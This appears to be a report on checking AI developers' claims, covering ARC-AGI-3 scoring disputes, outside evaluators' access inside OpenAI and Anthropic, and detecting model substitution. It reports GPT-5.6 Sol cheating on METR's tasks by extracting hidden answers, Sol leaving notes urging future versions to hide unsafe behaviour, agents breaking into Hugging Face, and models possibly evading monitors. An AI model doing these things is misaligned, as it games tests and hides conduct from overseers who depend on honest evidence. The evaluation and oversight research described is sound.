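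In at least one respect, ARC Prize did not follow its written policy. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all 12 runs in its report on Astra cost more, and one cost nearly $50,000. The policy also describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the earlier paper describes them as easier. ARC Prize compares scores on the two sets to detect leaks and overfitting, so it needs to know which score should normally be higher. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which fits the paper's description better than the policy's.

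### The argument about memory

At first, ARC Prize planned to give every model the same short prompt and no special harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that these harnesses did not carry over to games their builders hadn't seen.

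In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official setup handicapped its models. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of the earlier amount.

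François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but was willing to allow general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers could make comparisons less fair, and asked for clear reporting of settings and costs.

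### Two scores on one day

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the semi-private games, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

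| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

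The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored far higher using the adapter with effort set to "none" than using the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Both headline figures are the best of six runs. For the adapter this hardly matters, because even the worst run scored 96.7%. The Standard scores vary much more, and "low" effort scored worse than none. With only one run per setting, a reader can't tell whether that difference was due to chance.

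Both scores were honestly measured, because ARC Prize ran the same model on the same hidden games and published the results together, with costs. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter score shows what Astra can do with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any customer can use those features, so the higher score is relevant to people who build products with Astra. However, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so it can't fully inspect how Astra reached that score.

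OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". This fairly describes the adapter result, but OpenAI didn't name the harness in that sentence, and the model earned less than two-thirds of the available score with the Standard harness.

News outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted making this mistake itself. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold increase. Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings isn't comparable to the 99.9% either, because it came from the public games. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness NVIDIA built. Astra's near-perfect score therefore doesn't by itself show that it is better than its competitors.

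### What the certificate should say

Both scores could appear on certificates without confusing anyone if the certificates stated the test conditions. Steel buyers already expect this, since an impact test result is of little use to a tank builder without the test temperature.

| Entry | Lower score | Higher score | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, max effort | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Applying the score to a different version or setting |
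| Harness | Standard | Provider Adapter | Comparing scores from different conditions |
| Budget | $26,098 spent | $18,817 spent | Taking the result for the most the model can do |
| Attempts | One run, best of six settings | One run, best of six settings | Taking the best result for a typical one |
| Test set | ARC-AGI-3 semi-private, 55 games | The same | Confusing hidden questions with public ones |
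| Date | Published 3 September 2026 | The same | Relying on a test that has since leaked or changed |

The model entry needs more than a product name. In late 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was a different version. That version scored 53% at its medium setting, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A hash of the model's weights would distinguish such versions, but a customer who can't download the weights would need something like the signed answers that Schnabl and colleagues propose.

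The budget matters because a model's score may keep rising as the tester spends more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking skills in which using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising when the tokens ran out, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI recommends that reports also state the claim a test is meant to support and how the tester looked for cheating, leaked questions and faulty tasks.

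Including a date helps when a developer changes its figures. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed several results in the Astra announcement after publishing it. According to TNW's account of her findings, Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI also doubled Sol's score on a hacking test to 11.5%, using a result from a reasoning level it didn't sell. Some changes favoured competitors, and OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. An employee of Snorkel AI, a data company, suggested that developers explain each revision. If Northmoor sent an auditor the hash of its results table before publication, the auditor could also detect unannounced changes.

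### Who controls the questions

The four tiers separate most common kinds of score, but not the last two in this table.

| Kind of score | Tier | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A figure in the developer's own table | 1 | Whether the developer ran the test as described, and how often |
| A developer's score with published logs | 2 | Whether the logs are genuine, and whether other runs are missing |
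| A re-run by an independent owner of the test, on public questions | 4 | Whether the model had learned the answers |
| An outsider's run on questions the developer never saw | 4 | Whether the questions measure what people think they do |

Published logs are still useful, especially when an outsider produces them. ARC Prize staff studied 160 replays and reasoning records for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to see how the models had played, and released their analysis materials. A developer's logs would reach tier 3 if an independent auditor could check them against non-public records of every run.

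Even a test run by an independent body may be unconvincing if the developer has some control over the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems were new and unpublished, to keep them out of models' training data. Older models solved fewer than 2%, but OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% in a demonstration in December 2024. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until OpenAI unveiled o3. A contractor for Epoch AI complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding.

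The dispute was about access to the problems as well as money. A company that can read a test's questions and answers could train on them, or use them to choose the version of its model that scores best. Without records of how it used the questions, even an honest company can't prove that it did neither. The o3 score may have been genuine, but Epoch AI withheld information that readers needed to judge it.

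ARC Prize avoids part of this problem by disclosing its donors and withholding the hidden games from them. But it has tested several OpenAI models on the semi-private set since March 2026, and each test sends the games to OpenAI's computers. Only an agreement prevents OpenAI from storing them. Protected hardware of the kind Schnabl and colleagues used could enforce that agreement.

Hidden questions also need to differ from the public ones. Otherwise, a developer can generate and solve huge numbers of imitation puzzles and train a model on the solutions until almost nothing in the hidden set is new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, perhaps by accident. While solving puzzles written as grids of numbers, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although it had not been given ARC Prize's colour code. This suggests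 that its training data contained many ARC puzzles, but not that the hidden ones were among them. ARC Prize designed the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones.

### How many claims a reader can check

Most readers who want to check a developer's claim have only what the developer publishes. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applied a six-field rubric to 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to judge whether an outsider could reproduce each one. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or outsiders lacked access to what they would need to repeat the evaluation.

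OpenAI's sentence about Astra illustrates all three difficulties. "Saturates" has no agreed threshold, OpenAI doesn't specify the harness there, and the public can't run the semi-private games. A developer could easily fix the first two, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard for the failures he found. The third is harder to fix because publishing the questions would let developers train on them. A score on hidden questions will therefore rate poorly in a check that uses only published information, even if an independent tester produced the score.

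Chaudhury examined whether outsiders could check the claims, not whether the claims were correct, so the 21% is not the share that are true. He describes the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few to rank developers.

### Correct scores that mislead

Repeating a test can confirm a score without revealing that the test is faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, are broken. OpenAI's playbook from May describes common defects, such as missing files, ambiguous instructions, and scoring rules that reject correct solutions.

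Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 30 are broken, and a model solves 63 of the 70 sound ones, or 90%. The model scores 63% if the broken tasks reject every answer and 93% if they accept every answer. An outsider who repeats the test, or a protected machine that runs it and signs the result, will get the same misleading score, so someone has to examine the tasks themselves.

Models can also cheat on tests. In June 2026, the research organisation METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. A 50% time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code that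 revealed the hidden tests METR used for scoring.

METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is fully satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its longer tasks, which helps explain why the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

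METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An outsider's test had thus produced no usable number, and METR fell back partly on figures from the developer. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, which the next section describes.)

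According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 also fell, from about 13 hours to about 6, once METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating. A certificate for Sol or GPT-5.4 would need to state how the tester looked for cheating and how it scored the cases it found. It would also be uninformative about a model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly, a problem covered in a later section.

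## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An outsider who tests a model over the internet can't see how the developer trained it, how it behaves inside the company or which incidents the staff have recorded. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in the developer's offices with access to internal systems. METR is the best example to follow because its access grew in stages.

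### How METR's access grew

For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR ran its own tests and relied on OpenAI's written assurances for facts it couldn't test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and both the contract terms and results from unreleased models were confidential.

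In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also filled in a questionnaire. METR could test the models itself, but the questionnaire answers are still self-declarations, even if an outsider wrote the questions.

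An evaluator can accept a company's facts and still find its conclusion poorly supported. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR considered the results weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the lack of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

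For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought and updated answers to the questionnaire. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR found these incidents partly reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, it would probably catch more dangerous behaviour too. But this inference depends on which incidents OpenAI chose to share. METR also warned that if later models appeared to misbehave less, they might have learned to evade detection, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

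METR's confidentiality agreement required it to get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing about Sol. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would look only for trade secrets, and METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

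METR's staff also worked inside OpenAI that summer on two short projects. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, sent one researcher each to try out embedded access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether anything had been removed.

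The other project investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site. They had too much material to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

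Anthropic announced much broader access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR therefore can't recompute a model's training operations from its architecture, though it could still use chip-hour records if Anthropic shares them.

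| METR's work | What METR saw for itself | What it took on the company's word | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Results of its own tests | Written assurances | Review and approval before publication |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and their raw reasoning | Answers to a questionnaire | Some redactions; METR could say whether they mattered |
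| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model and their raw reasoning | Updated answers, incident reports and some test scores | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff |
| Embedded work at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal systems and records | Matters outside its access, such as model architecture | Narrow redactions, but no veto over findings |

Most evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact parts of their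 work. METR, at the top level, has similar publication rights, and its access is the closest to an employee's. It may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms were negotiated. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

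### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations. The other three, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and Transluce, which, like METR, evaluates AI models for safety risks. The table combines the announcements with press accounts.

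| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI lets it use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and saved training states, related training data, monitoring records, approved staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find faults and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved states of that model, records of its attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
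| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after the main training run | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. In practice, the four arrangements differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, and compares this to contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but this kind of work is closer to consultancy than to independently verifying a claim. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

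METR has more independence within a narrow area. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments for one training run, within agreed limits on access. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that the work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

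Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI had already found an example. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

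Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three are negative claims, so they pose the same difficulty as Northmoor's claim that its data contained no customer messages. If Apollo finds no subversion in one model's records for one month, it can say little about other models or months. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to test methods of preventing this kind of behaviour, so it may be judging some methods it helped to test.

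Apollo's position at OpenAI differs most clearly from METR's at Anthropic in the rules about staff. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team.

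The two arrangements are more alike in their publication terms. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It calls this right "meta-transparency", and it would have been useful to METR and Redwood in the summer.

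### What staff say, and when Apollo may publish it

When an OpenAI employee tells an Apollo evaluator something that appears in no document, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The attestation is a self-declaration by OpenAI, not a statement signed by a chip. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

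Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company's monitoring system was switched off for three days during a training run. (The incident is invented.) What Apollo can publish, and the tier of the resulting claim, depend on what happens next:

| What happens | What Apollo can publish | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI formally confirms the gap | The gap, on OpenAI's word | 1, or 2 if OpenAI supplies evidence |
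| Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring logs | The gap, on the basis of records Apollo has reviewed | 3 |
| OpenAI declines to confirm it, and Apollo can't find it in the records | The refusal and its effect on the conclusions | None |

If Apollo also ran its own test, such as checking whether the monitoring system would have caught a planted example, that result could reach tier 4. One report could therefore contain claims at all four tiers. A reader who knows only that Apollo wrote the report might give them all the same weight, although Apollo would be vouching for some and only passing on others. The rule separates the two kinds of evidence before publication, but readers benefit only if Apollo marks each statement with its source. Apollo could naturally add these labels to the account it has promised of its methods and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess.

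A rule of this kind makes sense because an engineer can be mistaken or may know only part of the story, and a company can less easily disown a formal statement than an informal remark. METR's earlier questionnaires also obtained formal statements, but METR asked for facts that the company was prepared to state. Under Apollo's rule, an employee can raise a matter that OpenAI would not have mentioned, and OpenAI must then confirm it, decline, or leave Apollo to look for other evidence.

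The rule also has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI might refuse to attest to a statement because it is false, secret or embarrassing, and a reader who learns only of the refusal can't tell which. Second, to ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI roughly what it heard. If only a few approved employees know about the monitoring system, OpenAI may be able to guess who talked. An employee who foresees this may tell Apollo nothing, which would leave Apollo without even a refusal to report.

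### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed study so far from this kind of access. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

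METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The estimate includes several models Anthropic hasn't released.

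Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

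The evidence for these findings varies in quality. The change in pace is a tier 3 claim, because METR reviewed non-public records but did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Employees also reported, in informal polls and interviews, that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but in May METR had pointed to research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The 80% share is a judgement about causes, which nobody could confirm from logs alone.

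Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

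Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. Both reasons are plausible, though commercial sensitivity is also a reason to conceal things the public should know. Anthropic could give a second evaluator the same evidence and let them report whether they agreed with METR, which would provide a check without publishing Anthropic's methods.

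### Did Anthropic's own figures disagree?

On 22 September, six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic published the system card, or accompanying technical report, for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's estimate in the card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

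The two documents overlap but don't measure quite the same thing. METR's 1.9 is the change in pace from all causes, whereas Anthropic's finding concerns only the part due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution alone would raise the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate,

which is still short of a doubling. This is only a rough comparison, because the 80% describes October 2026 while the 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025.

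METR's study also included evidence that the September card may not reflect, because Anthropic finished training one of the study's unreleased models in September or October. The word "sustained" also sets a stricter test than a rate averaged over a year. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, METR's result neither contradicts the card nor confirms it.

An earlier document shows more clearly what outside access can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from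 one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence fairly reported the central estimate, so it would have passed a check of that number. But it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already.

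### Promised access and actual access

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Several critics say the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be valuable because they show what staff told one another before they knew an evaluator would ask.

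OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they may satisfy the Accord but not Altman's stronger promise, which the announcement doesn't mention.

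The most telling criticism comes from the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo could make its criticisms public because it had negotiated rights that it might not have had under the 2025 contracts.

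Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators investigate. The objection is strongest where OpenAI chooses the people, the models and the period, because it can then steer an evaluator away from a problem without redacting anything. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings is a stronger protection, but Anthropic still chose METR and can decide whether to renew the arrangement.

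Some security professionals doubt that such small teams are enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station permanently in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped that other developers would follow Anthropic. The two views are compatible if the findings are taken to cover only what the team had time to examine.

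More evaluators would not help much if employees were afraid to talk to them. This has become a practical concern since OpenAI dismissed staff who dealt with evaluators. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in a Fortune opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that the company's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing. A dismissal may have nothing to do with what someone told an evaluator, but colleagues who don't know the reason may still decide to keep quiet. The private interviews that METR proposed in October would offer them some protection, whereas with a list of approved employees, OpenAI would know in advance who might have spoken.

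## Where digital evidence differs from testing a piece of metal

An inspector at a steel mill and an evaluator inside OpenAI do similar jobs with different material. Steel is nearly the same throughout a batch, keeps traces of how the mill made it, and breaks at the same load whether or not anyone is measuring. Models, logs and data files lack some of these properties and have others that steel lacks, and each difference changes what a certificate needs to include.

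### Identity

A hash identifies a file more reliably than a stamped heat number identifies a metal plate. A dishonest dealer can grind off the number and stamp on another, but a substituted file won't match the original's hash.

A scratched plate usually keeps a readable stamp, but a tiny change to one of Alder's parameters produces a completely different hash, even if no user could notice the effect. Companies that run models often store the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. The converted file's hash no longer matches the one on the certificate, and comparing the two can't show whether the conversion meaningfully changed the model's behavior. A certificate should therefore list the hash of every version the developer serves and identify which ones were tested.

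Customers who use a model over the internet never have the model file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for the practice of covertly running a different model from the one the provider advertises and bills for. A provider might send only a randomly chosen subset of requests to a cheaper model, or recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model.

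*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect partial substitution from the returned text alone. The auditor sends 200 questions and uses her own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is, word by word. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, but a change of settings tends to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less so. A substitute model adds individual answers that remain surprising after the auditor corrects for this common shift. She counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and suspects substitution if there are more than honest settings would produce.

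TokenRhythm tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that replaced 10% of the answers. Sending 200 requests cost under 16 cents. But the method almost never detected one substitute, an older Qwen model running on its developer's own platform. With typical user settings, the chance of detection was zero when this model gave 10% of the answers and 7% when it gave 25%. When another provider served the same older model, the method detected a 10% substitution 69% of the time.

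Checks can also raise false alarms. Among 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9% per check. If the checks were independent, an auditor who checked that service every month would have about a 58% chance of wrongly suspecting it at least once in a year, so she should repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so an auditor with access to them could apply it, but the hospital that uses Northmoor's chatbot over the internet couldn't. Brundage and colleagues propose similar statistical signatures for auditors at AAL-2. A certificate for an online service should record whether anyone made this comparison, how often, and the smallest substitution it could have detected.

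### Traces of the past

A laboratory can cut a sliver from an old steel plate and measure its carbon and manganese again, so a mill that reports false chemistry risks exposure for as long as the plate exists. The steel's grains, visible under a microscope, also give clues to how the mill heated and cooled it.

An outsider can learn much less from Alder's weights. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up the same 810 gigabytes whether its developer trained it on 4 trillion tokens or 16 trillion. An outsider could test the model's abilities and guess at the compute, but a more efficient developer may get the same abilities from fewer operations. They might also recover a few memorised passages from the model's answers, but not the rest of its training data.

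The auditor has to rely on records instead, and a program can write a year of log entries in seconds, with any dates. Hashing the log helps only if the auditor receives the hash early enough. Suppose Northmoor sends her a hash of Alder's logs after the European Commission has questioned its compute total. The hash would reveal any later changes, but Northmoor could have rewritten the logs the previous evening. If she had received a new hash every day during training, Northmoor would have had to falsify the logs from the first day to deceive her, and keep them consistent for 100 days, before it knew what questions anyone would ask.

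For test scores, early commitments also keep a developer from repeating a test and publishing only the best run. If Alder has a 70% chance of answering each of the 500 chemistry questions correctly, its score will typically vary by about two percentage points from run to run. The best of ten runs would average about 73%. Northmoor could publish that run with a genuine log and omit the other nine. To prevent this, the auditor can have Northmoor commit to the model, the settings and the number of runs before the first question. Northmoor then can't publish a lucky score from an earlier practice run, although it could still use practice runs to train Alder on the questions.

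A certificate based on digital records should give the date of each commitment and the date the developer first knew the result. A steel certificate can omit when the mill recorded each result, because the buyer can cut another test piece.

### What a sample can represent

A mill can test one piece and certify a batch because the metal in a batch is nearly uniform. Steel also generally becomes tougher as it warms, so a plate that passes an impact test at −20 °C should also pass at 0 °C. The tank builder can therefore test the worst conditions she expects.

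Prompts have no comparable order. A model may refuse a blunt request for a dangerous recipe but comply when the user asks for it as part of a story. An auditor also cannot try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the meaningful ones to draw a fair sample from them.

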